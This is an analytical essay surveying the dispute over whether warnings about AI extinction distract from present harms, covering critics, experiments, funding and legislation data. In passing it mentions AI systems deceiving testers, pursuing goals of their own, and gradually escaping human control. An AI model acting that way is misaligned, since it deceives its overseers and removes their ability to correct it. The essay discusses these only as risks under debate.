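Dennett argues that the Singularity distracts people from being vigilant about their reliance on computers, but he doesn't accuse anyone of profiting from the distraction. He doesn't show that people who fear superintelligence are less careful about this reliance, and one might expect them to be more careful. His description of machines as "basically clueless in almost all regards" is also out of date. But people can gradually surrender control to capable machines as well as clueless ones. If an AI company lets its models do more of its research because they do it well, its staff will understand less and less of the work, even though each step seemed sensible. Many of the people Dennett criticised fear this gradual loss of control.

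*Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (Floridi, 2022) is harsher than Floridi's earlier essay about the two churches. He used to find belief in the Singularity funny, but now called it "irresponsibly distracting" and a preoccupation of rich countries. He thought it draws concern away from climate change and from the 2.2 billion people without safely managed drinking water. He compared the future of AI to a dark room in which some people panic about monsters, when they should turn on the light and avoid bumping into the furniture. The only beneficiaries he mentioned were the mass media, which use extraordinary claims about AI for marketing.

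The figures on water are terrible, but they don't show that anyone neglected the problem because of AI. A philosopher who stops writing about superintelligence may turn to bias in hiring software. That work does nothing for people without clean water either, so by Floridi's standard it would be irresponsible too, as would most philosophy.

He was also very sure there was nothing to worry about. A few months before ChatGPT appeared, he wrote that current and foreseeable technologies had the intelligence of an abacus, which is zero, and that adding zeros only gives zero. He could still say this after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because he believes machines can act successfully without intelligence. But if a machine can outdo mathematicians without intelligence, it may not need intelligence to escape people's control.

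### The quarrel of 2023

Worry about superintelligence became prominent in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with existential risk, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May the heads of several leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

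Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan replied the next day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They said that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. This is a fair test of an executive's sincerity, but it is less fair to someone who thinks the danger is ten years away and will take that long to prepare for.

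In June 2023, the Nature editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" argued that talk of doom encourages countries to race each other to build AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. It also argued that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate, leaving the public without a say.

Huw Price, a philosopher, and Matthew Connelly, a historian, answered the editors in July with *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023). Both had held senior posts at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they were defending their own field. They thought it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once, especially when the two are connected. For example, if apps designed to be addictive damage people's mental health, societies will find it harder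 to deal with every other threat.

Price and Connelly's main argument was that the worse a possible error is, the surer people need to be before they rule it out. Emergency rooms test many healthy people with mild chest pain, because an unnecessary test is much less serious than sending home someone with a failing heart. Criminal courts make the opposite choice, and acquit some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Price and Connelly suggested one in ten million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight, as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. They argued that the editors of Nature could not possibly know that the risk from AI was that low.

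This is a good answer to the editors' description of the warnings as "fearmongering", but it does not answer their claim about consequences, because talking about a real danger can still have bad effects. A newspaper reader can easily worry about two kinds of risk, but a parliamentary committee has a limited number of days to hear evidence.

*AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023) noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting their "trust and safety" teams, who dealt with harm from current systems. It also noted that the British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the most advanced models. The companies made these cuts during a wave of layoffs across the industry, so fear of superintelligence may not have caused them. Still, critics are entitled to ask why a company would choose to pay for research on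 future dangers while dismissing the people who deal with present ones.

### The ideologies called TESCREAL

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want to spread through space and re-engineer the universe, "rationalism" here refers to the community around LessWrong, and longtermists think the effects of our actions on the far future matter most. Torres is a former longtermist, and Gebru says Google fired her over her concerns, including some about language models.

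In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) summarises a 2024 paper by Gebru and Torres, who believe that the TESCREAL movements drive the race to build AGI and descend from twentieth-century eugenics by way of transhumanism. They argue that a company claiming to protect humanity from a future AI can call itself a safety organisation while it releases unsafe products today. On its own page about the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru's research institute DAIR accuses the movement of using the language of safety to "evade accountability". The distraction benefits the companies and their billionaire backers, and it reduces both accountability and funding for more useful research.

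In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Torres, Gebru gave the example of Elon Musk, whose company faced a large racial discrimination case in California. She argued that under an ideology in which Musk should save all of humanity, he should not worry about discrimination in his factory. She also spoke of Kenyan workers who had filtered ChatGPT's outputs, one of whom said five months of the work had left him in such a state that he lost his family. Her other examples were refugees whom governments use AI to turn away, and people falsely accused of crimes after a face-recognition system misidentified them.

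Torres explained how arithmetic can make the roughly 1.3 billion people now living in severe poverty seem unimportant. By one estimate, 10⁵⁸ people could live in the future. If every possible person counts equally, reducing the chance of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ is worth 10¹⁸ lives, more than a hundred million times the number of people alive today.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns for accountability in the use of AI, think this arithmetic makes cooperation impossible. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), they accept that long-term risks matter and that work on present and future dangers could in theory inform each other. But they argue that anyone who calculates this way must always put extinction first, so that "one framework is designed to override the other". They add that extinction is a convenient risk for companies to discuss,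 because profits continue if AI remains controllable, and nobody will be left to care about them if it doesn't.

The objection applies to people who reason from 10⁵⁸ future lives, but not to someone like Soares, who is worried about people already alive, including the Kenyan workers. The point about profits also overlooks regulation. If a legislature takes the warning seriously and delays a company's next product, the company can lose money long before any extinction.

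Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether the label "TESCREAL" is informative, since it covers both people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible and people who want a treaty to forbid it. Gebru calls their hopes of utopia and fears of apocalypse two sides of the same coin, and points out that Musk signed the letter calling for a pause and then announced his own AI company. That is a good reason to distrust Musk, but it doesn't apply to Soares, who has no AI company.

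Gebru is closer to some of the people she criticises than the acronym TESCREAL suggests. She and Torres want researchers to build systems with clear and limited purposes, because nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything. Engineers can test a car's brakes because they know what brakes are for. Someone who fears superintelligence could accept this argument in full. Like the link to religion, the link to eugenics adds little to it.

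### Impossible and dangerous

The science journalist Adam Becker combined several of these complaints in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). According to Science News' *Tech billionaires' vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous*, Becker thinks that billionaires' visions of life in space with superintelligent servants divert attention from global warming, inequality and the risk of nuclear war, which he regards as political and social problems that technology cannot solve. In a favourable review, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, Farrell (2025) quotes Becker's name for the belief he is attacking, the "ideology of technological salvation", which holds that people only have to make AI safe and technology will take care of everything else.

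There is direct evidence that some powerful people dismiss present harms because of AI they expect in the future. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* reports that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said people need not worry about the emissions of AI systems because AGI will solve climate change. Schmidt was distracted by hope, though most of the critics direct their complaints at people who warn of extinction.

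Farrell, a political scientist, thinks the forecast also influenced foreign policy. He writes that prominent people in the Biden administration expected something like Vinge's Singularity soon, and that this was the main reason the United States denied China the most advanced chips for training AI. He bases this partly on private conversations, which others cannot check. The same administration still acted on present harms, since Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses.

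Milan Ćirković, a Belgrade astronomer sympathetic to transhumanism, reviewed Becker's book with open contempt in *The penalty of Adams* (2026), accusing Becker of contradicting himself. Vampires would be worth insuring against if they existed, but nobody worries about them because they don't. Ćirković argues that Becker likewise cannot call superintelligence an impossible fantasy and also demand heavy regulation to stop companies from developing it. He also sees a contradiction in Becker's claim that people will never leave Earth and his warning that settling space will use up resources.

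Farrell's review suggests an answer to Ćirković's objection by comparing AGI to the philosopher's stone, on which the Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II squandered his realm's money. An adviser who was certain that nobody could turn lead into gold could still have asked Rudolf to stop the alchemists from emptying the treasury and pouring mercury into the river. An impossible project can do great damage, and it wastes everything people spend on it. The objection works only against a critic who wants rules to prevent superintelligence itself while insisting that it can never exist.

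Ćirković also rejects Becker's distinction between technological and social problems. He uses the novelist Ursula Le Guin's very broad definition of technology, "the active human interface with the material world", and concludes that social solutions are technology too. Redefining the word does not settle the argument. He could instead have pointed to global warming, one of Becker's main examples, which people are reducing partly with laws and partly with solar panels that engineers have made cheap.

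However, he does not side with people who fear AI. He calls it "unsupported nonsense" to claim that AI must exterminate humanity because it is the next step in evolution. He defends the study of existential risks because no future, including Becker's, is possible unless people survive.

### The argument in premises

Most of these critics made their case in essays, interviews and popular books, where they did not have to set out every step. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it as a formal argument, drawing on the Nature editorial, a blog post by David Thorstad and a report of Gebru's remarks at a conference. The first premise is that talk about existential risk increases hype and investment, gives more influence to executives who want to regulate themselves, leads companies to steer discussion towards the future, and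 leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet. The second premise is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion is that talk about existential risk distracts from that harm.

Swoboda and colleagues asked three questions about each effect.

| Alleged effect | Does it happen? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract? |
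|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | They found no evidence, and think ChatGPT explains it better | Not necessarily. The money could help with both kinds of risk |
| Executives dominate policy debates and call for self-regulation | Partly. Academics, politicians and campaigners also speak up | Probably not. Executives already had money and power | It could, but warnings of extinction strengthen the case for regulation |
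| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | There is little evidence. Google publicly condemned its own image generator's biased pictures | Doubtful. OpenAI allegedly used restrictive agreements to keep staff quiet | To some extent, if companies play down current harms |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | Mostly not. California passed laws on deepfakes | No. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

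They also rejected the second premise, because attention to one risk need not come at the expense of another. They cited data collected by Erich Grunewald that suggest concern about present harms held steady or grew. They admitted there may be some trade-offs, but concluded that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported".

Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter calling for a pause, so he has a professional interest in the paper's conclusion. But readers can check the argument themselves, and the paper includes trade-offs that a biased author would have had good reason to leave out.

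The wording of the premises is a bigger problem. The second premise mentions all four effects together, though a critic needs only one to be real and distracting. The first requires talk of existential risk to cause each effect. That is fair to the editors of Nature, who did make causal claims, but less fair to Thorstad and Gebru, who mainly say that companies use such talk to look responsible and avoid blame. A company can do this even if it was already powerful, just as a politician can use a foreign crisis to draw attention away from bad news without having caused the crisis. Swoboda and colleagues say they are not attributing the argument to anyone in particular, but their refutation leaves the complaint about accountability largely unanswered.

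Some of their evidence is also thin. Google's remarks about one embarrassing product show that companies respond to bad publicity, which few people doubted. The veto is weaker evidence than it was, because a year later the same governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a different law on catastrophic risk. But he also signed a law that autumn to protect people, especially children, who use chatbots as companions, and the fact that he signed both supports their case in another way.

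### Shared measures and real trade-offs

Advocates say that concern about future AI often helps with present harms. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an article for TIME, Brauner and Chan argued that dealing with current problems could help prevent extinction. Some measures serve both purposes. A whistleblower law protects both an employee who finds that a hiring tool rejects women and one who finds that a new model deceives its testers. Rules that make companies test their systems before release, report accidents and pay for damage are useful against both fraud and much worse dangers.

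Advocates also point out that companies usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco and energy companies did for decades. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, which they should have welcomed if warnings of extinction were good for business. A critic can reply that Gebru's theory predicts this, because a company that wants to look responsible will support warnings until they lead to binding rules. Their opposition still shows that warnings can lead to laws the companies do not want, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in Nature that these warnings weaken regulation.

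Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2023 reply to the statement on extinction, said in 2025 that he had been wrong to think such warnings distract from present harms. He had considered two ways they might do so, by changing what individuals worry about and by weakening the groups that lobby for action on present harms. He thinks neither has happened, and that since Biden's executive order the two camps have often benefited from each other's work, although they seldom cooperate. Survey experiments have directly tested whether such warnings change what individuals worry about.

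But not every safeguard serves both purposes. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing racist and abusive material from a model's training data. This reduces bias, but it may do nothing to stop a very capable system from pursuing goals of its own. Laws that apply only to the largest models may cover a dangerous new system but not a small program that wrongly stops somebody's housing benefit.

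Some safeguards conflict. When a company publishes a model for anyone to download, outside researchers can examine it for bias much more easily, but criminals can also remove its protections. Someone has to decide which concern matters more, and calling the two complementary doesn't help with that decision.

Money is limited too. Loi and colleagues report that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on keeping AI systems in line with human goals, and that money cannot also fund investigations of discrimination. But 75 times as much, $25.2 billion, went into generative AI in 2023. Campaigners who want money to repair the damage done by AI might get more of it from taxes on AI companies or lawsuits against them than by persuading a foundation to change its priorities. The British government's £100 million may not have come at the expense of work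 on present harms, since ministers who were not afraid of advanced AI might have spent it on something unrelated, such as roads.

Influence is harder to measure. Loi and colleagues describe how a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the US Senate's work on AI. This shows that people worried about existential risk gained political access, as most successful lobbyists do. To show that this access distracted from present harms, the critics would also have to name something Heinrich neglected because of it.

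The hardest part of the objection to answer is that staff and time are limited. A regulator with forty inspectors may have to decide how many should test whether new models can help people make biological weapons, and how many should check hiring software. An inspector doing one job is unavailable for the other, so the regulator has to judge how likely the forecast is to come true.

### Who else calls it an illusion

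Gebru, Becker and AlgorithmWatch want governments to regulate AI more strictly. Others call the danger imaginary because they want less regulation. In 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to a loose coalition of scientists and celebrities who had warned about AI. Its president named Musk and Stephen Hawking, and deplored their "feverish hand-wringing". Floridi cited the award as an example of people mocking the worry, but the joke also had a political purpose, since a Luddite is someone who obstructs useful machines.

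Spiked's *The problem with AI apocalypticism* (2023) similarly connected the "doomsday narrative" with a rush to regulate, led by the European Union. In the same month, the editors of Nature wrote that the narrative weakened calls for regulation. They cannot both be right about its overall effect in the same place. Spiked's example is poor because the European Commission had proposed its AI law in April 2021, two years before the warnings Spiked was complaining about.

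When Newsom vetoed the California bill, he said it focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could be just as dangerous. Many critics of superintelligence would recognise this argument. He also said the bill could burden the state's AI companies. The veto left California without such a law for the time being, even though his first objection was a reason to broaden the bill and only the second was a reason to weaken it.

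President Donald Trump went further on 14 September 2026, when he called fears that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (September 2026). Calling a fear a hoax is a more serious charge than calling it an illusion in Freud's sense, because it implies that somebody is lying. Like Gebru, Trump was inviting people to distrust those who raise the alarm, but she wants the companies to be more accountable, while he wants them to face fewer rules.

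His tone soon changed. Three weeks later he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...* (October 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management. But he added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026).

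Trump continued to oppose strict rules after he stopped calling the danger a hoax. This suggests that the hoax claim was never his main reason for opposing them, and that he could justify his opposition just as well by citing competition with China.

Trump's record is a problem for the hope that people who stop fearing superintelligence will turn to present harms, though critics are no more to blame when a president uses their argument than Soares is when a company uses his. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, ending its measures on bias and fraud along with its reporting rules for the most powerful models. He did sign a law against sexual deepfakes later that year.

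## Studies of whether future risks crowd out present concerns

Worry about superintelligence could distract people from present harms or lead institutions to spend less money and time on them. Two political scientists have tested the effect on people's attention with an experiment. The evidence about institutions consists mostly of counts of papers, grants and laws, which both sides can cite.

### Headlines about extinction

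In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses beforehand, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read five about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third group read five about AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that no group's headlines would sound more sensational than another's. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely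 various outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact those outcomes would have.

The table gives the change in average ratings among people who read about existential risk. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
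| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

Headlines about extinction made people take extinction somewhat more seriously, but did not consistently make them take present harms less seriously. Five of the six figures for present harms show increases, though most are small enough to be chance.

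The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold about three would appear to be confirmed by chance even if headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the fall was just short of significance (p = 0.051). The June result implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as May's, so there is probably no such effect among Americans. But half the participants in May were British, and the June experiment included no Britons.

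In the June experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange because an existential harm would mean the end of humanity. Perhaps many people gave a high impact rating to anything that sounded bad.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, concluded from Hoes's experiments that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". It noted that Hoes had called the existential danger "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result, so any bias she had would have favoured the distraction claim. That is a good reason to trust the finding, but Hoes's own conclusion was narrower. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said only that discussing long-term risks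 does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

### What the experiments leave out

The experiments measured ratings, which can all rise together. For example, a participant can rate both extinction and job losses nine out of ten. The experiments therefore could not detect the trade-offs people have to make when they divide a limited budget.

The headlines about extinction also did not displace any others, because the control group had read nothing. In a newsroom, a story about extinction may replace one about a man police arrested because of a face-recognition error. Readers would then worry less about face recognition because they never heard of the case, but an experiment in which the researchers choose the headlines cannot detect this effect. And five headlines are few compared with the years of coverage that critics complain about.

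Swoboda and colleagues based their version of the distraction argument on what investors, executives, companies and politicians do, so a survey of the general public tests none of its premises. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)* similarly treats the experiments as evidence against the idea that future risks simply distract individuals, but regards the effects on funding, regulators and the political agenda as open questions.

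### A weak message

If warnings of extinction were capturing the public's attention, they should be good at moving people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages about AI would make people most likely to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four.

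Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-to-last in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Every respondent saw a mixture of themes, so the test could not show whether reading about extinction makes people care less about jobs. It also measured only the themes' relative appeal, so one had to come last even if all six would have persuaded many people to sign something.

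Even so, the result counts against the view that the public neglects present harms because extinction is more exciting. When respondents had to choose, they put concerns about jobs and children ahead of extinction. Warnings about extinction may still influence ministers or wealthy donors even if they don't persuade the public, and critics such as Loi and colleagues were mainly objecting to that kind of influence.

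Trippenbach and colleagues take existential risk seriously. They write that people in the AI safety community, themselves included, were "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". They now recommend that campaigners talk about jobs and children to build support for measures against AI's risks in general. If campaigners follow this advice, fear of extinction will lead to more talk about present harms. A critic might then object that they care about those harms only as a means to something else.

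Their explanation for the weak result is less convincing than the result. It relies partly on terror management theory's claim that reminders of death make people defensive, an effect the large replications failed to find. A simpler explanation is that nobody has seen a superintelligence, whereas most people know someone who could lose a job.

### Worrying about both

Opinion polls suggest that the two kinds of worry often coexist. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, in which 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. They also report that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI. If 57% of a population have one worry and 60% have another, at least 17% must have both, and the true overlap is probably much larger.

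The same survey found that people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. For most of the public, then, other issues in the news are more likely than superintelligence to crowd out concern about biased software.

Experts do not divide neatly into those worried about present harms and those worried about future risks either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence (2026)* reports a survey of 272 specialists, who assessed 24 kinds of risk ranging from discrimination and fraud to AI that pursues its own goals. According to TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*, they judged that 18 of the 24 had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe if current trends continue. Only six of the 24 are failings of AI systems themselves, such as dangerous capabilities or goals that conflict with human ones. At least twelve of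 the 18 must therefore be among the other risks, which are largely harms that already occur on a smaller scale, so these experts may see some future catastrophes as larger versions of present harms.

### Shares and amounts

Suppose newspapers, funders and legislators give AI's dangers 100 units of attention in one year, 80 to present harms and 20 to future risks. A few years later the total has doubled to 200, but the share for present harms has fallen from 80% to 60%. Present harms now receive 120 units and future risks 80.

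A critic can say that present harms have lost a quarter of their share of attention, and an advocate can reply that they receive 50% more attention than before, and both are correct. A charity that investigates wrongful arrests will care more about the amount, because it needs money to pay its staff. The share matters more where the total cannot grow. If a parliamentary committee has a fixed 100 days for the subject, a fall from 80% to 60% takes 20 days away from present harms. The total would have to grow by a third, to about 133 days, for 60% of it to equal the original 80 days.

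Measuring the effect of the warnings about the future requires an estimate of how much attention present harms would have received without them, which neither figure provides. If ChatGPT would have doubled total attention anyway, and present harms would have kept their 80% share, they would have received 160 units instead of 120, so the warnings reduced attention to them by 40 units. If the warnings attracted all the additional attention, present harms would have stayed at 80 units without them, so the warnings added 40.

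### Searches and grants

Erich Grunewald tried to make such an estimate in late 2023, after warnings of extinction became prominent that spring. He works in AI governance and described himself as closer to the people who worry about existential risk. He analysed Google searches since January 2022 for 14 topics, including present harms, well-known critics such as Gebru, and the organisations they work for.

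Grunewald estimated how searches for each topic changed when interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation. Searches for Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of AI hype, rose by 0.4 standard deviations, and those for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3. Grunewald named copyright as the only present harm that existential risk may have crowded out, but in his figures searches for "AI ethics" also fell, by 0.1. The other ten effects were indistinguishable from zero.

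The model assumes that no hidden cause affected both sets of searches, which Grunewald admitted was unrealistic. His raw figures also show why changes in amounts are hard to interpret. Searches for copyright rose more than those for any other topic on his list, even though the model implied that interest in existential risk had held them back.

He found no sign that funding for work on present harms was declining. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 (about $114,000 a year) and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023 (about $443,000 a year). Ford's support for DAIR, Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. However, foundations often take months to approve a grant, so some of this money may reflect priorities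 from before the warnings.

Grunewald's best evidence for the critics was the AI safety summit that the British government held that November, where three of the four discussions of risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. A summit has a fixed number of sessions, so one subject takes time from another. The organisers said that other international bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation. The summit also probably would not have taken place without the fear of advanced AI.

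Search data from later years give little support to the idea that extinction dominates public attention. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through 2025, despite the open letters and summits. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of warnings about extinction, then rose in late August 2025 as newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

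### Two literatures

Researchers who study existential risk and those who study present harms mostly work apart, in fields called AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found 2,874 papers on safety, 2,959 on ethics and 609 that mixed the two.

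Ethics research had therefore not disappeared, but totals for the whole period cannot show whether it would have grown faster without competition from safety research. The two fields together made up only about 6% of the papers, so if safety research expanded, it could have drawn people from the other 94%, such as those trying to make models faster or more accurate. Many safety papers also have little to do with superintelligence. Some are about keeping a system reliable when conditions differ from those in its training data, which matters to anyone who rides in a driverless car today.

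Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations took place within one field, a split they consider harmful. The split is not evidence of crowding out, since both fields can prosper without working together. It may also be shallower than the 83% figure implies, because 51% of researchers with at least two papers in the collection had used the vocabulary of both fields.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined whether AI ethics and AI safety papers discuss each other's field. They collected 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences and 1,780 safety papers from journals, laboratories and individual researchers. The totals are similar because of how they built the collection, so they don't show how much each field produces. They had a language model score how seriously each paper engaged with the other field.

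About 95% of the papers did not engage seriously with the other field. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned it. Only 32 papers rejected the other side's approach outright, about 26 of them from ethics. Some made the familiar complaint that focusing on future threats hides the harm existing systems do. The scoring was rough, because the researchers' judgements at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Even so, the dispute, which was prominent in the press in 2023, appeared in less than 1% of these papers.

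### Bills and laws

If superintelligence dominated American lawmakers' attention, their documents should discuss it often. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) draws on a language model's classification of 684 federal documents about AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, proposals and agency papers. The table covers eight of the study's 24 risks.

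| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all documents | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| Fraud and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23% | 62 |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 130 | 19% | 50 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 2 |
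| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 |

AI pursuing its own goals, the danger that most worries people like Soares, appears in only 38 documents, while discrimination appears in more than twice as many. Critics are right that officials have neglected environmental harm and the quality of jobs, but a subject mentioned so rarely can hardly have crowded them out.

National security is a more likely cause of any crowding out. It appears in 415 of the documents, while finance and insurance appear in 93, although the experts who rated each industry's vulnerability considered finance extremely vulnerable to most of the risks. Even this comparison could mislead, because the collection leaves out general laws. Banks and employers must obey laws against fraud and discrimination whether or not those laws mention AI, but no comparable older law deals with software that escapes human control.

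Bills in American states show a similar pattern. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, sorted 210 bills from 2025 by main subject. Bills about the most advanced models made up 2.9% of the total, and bills in a separate AI safety category made up 5.4%. Automated decisions with serious consequences for people accounted for 11.7%, employment for 9.6% and health for 8.8%.

A critic could make a stronger case from state legislation in 2026, when protection against algorithmic discrimination shrank while laws on catastrophic risk spread, as one would expect if future risks were crowding out present concerns. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) describes the "near total collapse" of broad protection against discrimination by algorithms. Colorado, which had passed the leading law against it in 2024, cut that law back severely. Engine's *As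 the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* reports that Illinois became the third state with a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models.

Opposition to AI regulation is a more likely cause, though. Gluck and colleagues report that industry and free-market groups had opposed broad laws like Colorado's, arguing that they would stifle innovation. In December 2025 President Trump also ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws that he considered too burdensome. These opponents did not want legislators to concentrate on superintelligence instead, and the Trump administration has consistently opposed state laws on advanced models too.

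State lawmakers also paid more attention to other present harms in the same months. By July 2026, states had passed 109 AI laws that year, including 14 on companion chatbots. Only two states had passed companion chatbot laws in 2025. Trump's order against state AI laws had exempted child safety, which probably helped. Which present harms a legislature addresses can therefore depend more on the politics of each harm than on fear of extinction.

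### How to find crowding out in institutions

Economists have measured crowding out in another area, disaster relief. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. When a disaster coincided with another big story, such as the Olympic Games, American television covered it less and the US government was less likely to send relief. The Olympics don't affect how badly earthquake victims need help, so the difference must have come from competition for attention.

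Someone could apply this method to AI, because the timing of famous scientists' warnings about extinction is unrelated to the timing of wrongful arrests caused by face-recognition errors. If newspapers gave those arrests less space in the weeks after a warning, and regulators opened fewer investigations, critics would have strong evidence that the warnings crowd out present concerns. The researchers would also need to compare those weeks with weeks dominated by other big stories, such as a royal wedding, since any big story displaces smaller ones and the effect may not be specific to superintelligence.

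Inside an organisation, evidence of crowding out would be in staff lists and budgets. Suppose a regulator moves ten of its forty inspectors from checking hiring software to testing for biological weapons and does not replace them. Work on present harms then loses a quarter of the regulator's inspectors. If the legislature, alarmed by the same danger, instead pays for ten new inspectors, the original forty can continue their work. Ten people test for weapons in both cases, so counting only them would not show whether work on present harms had shrunk.

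The same records could settle the complaint about technology companies that cut their trust and safety teams in 2023 while spending more on research into future dangers. Their budgets would show whether the companies spent the savings on that research, spent them on building new models, or kept them.
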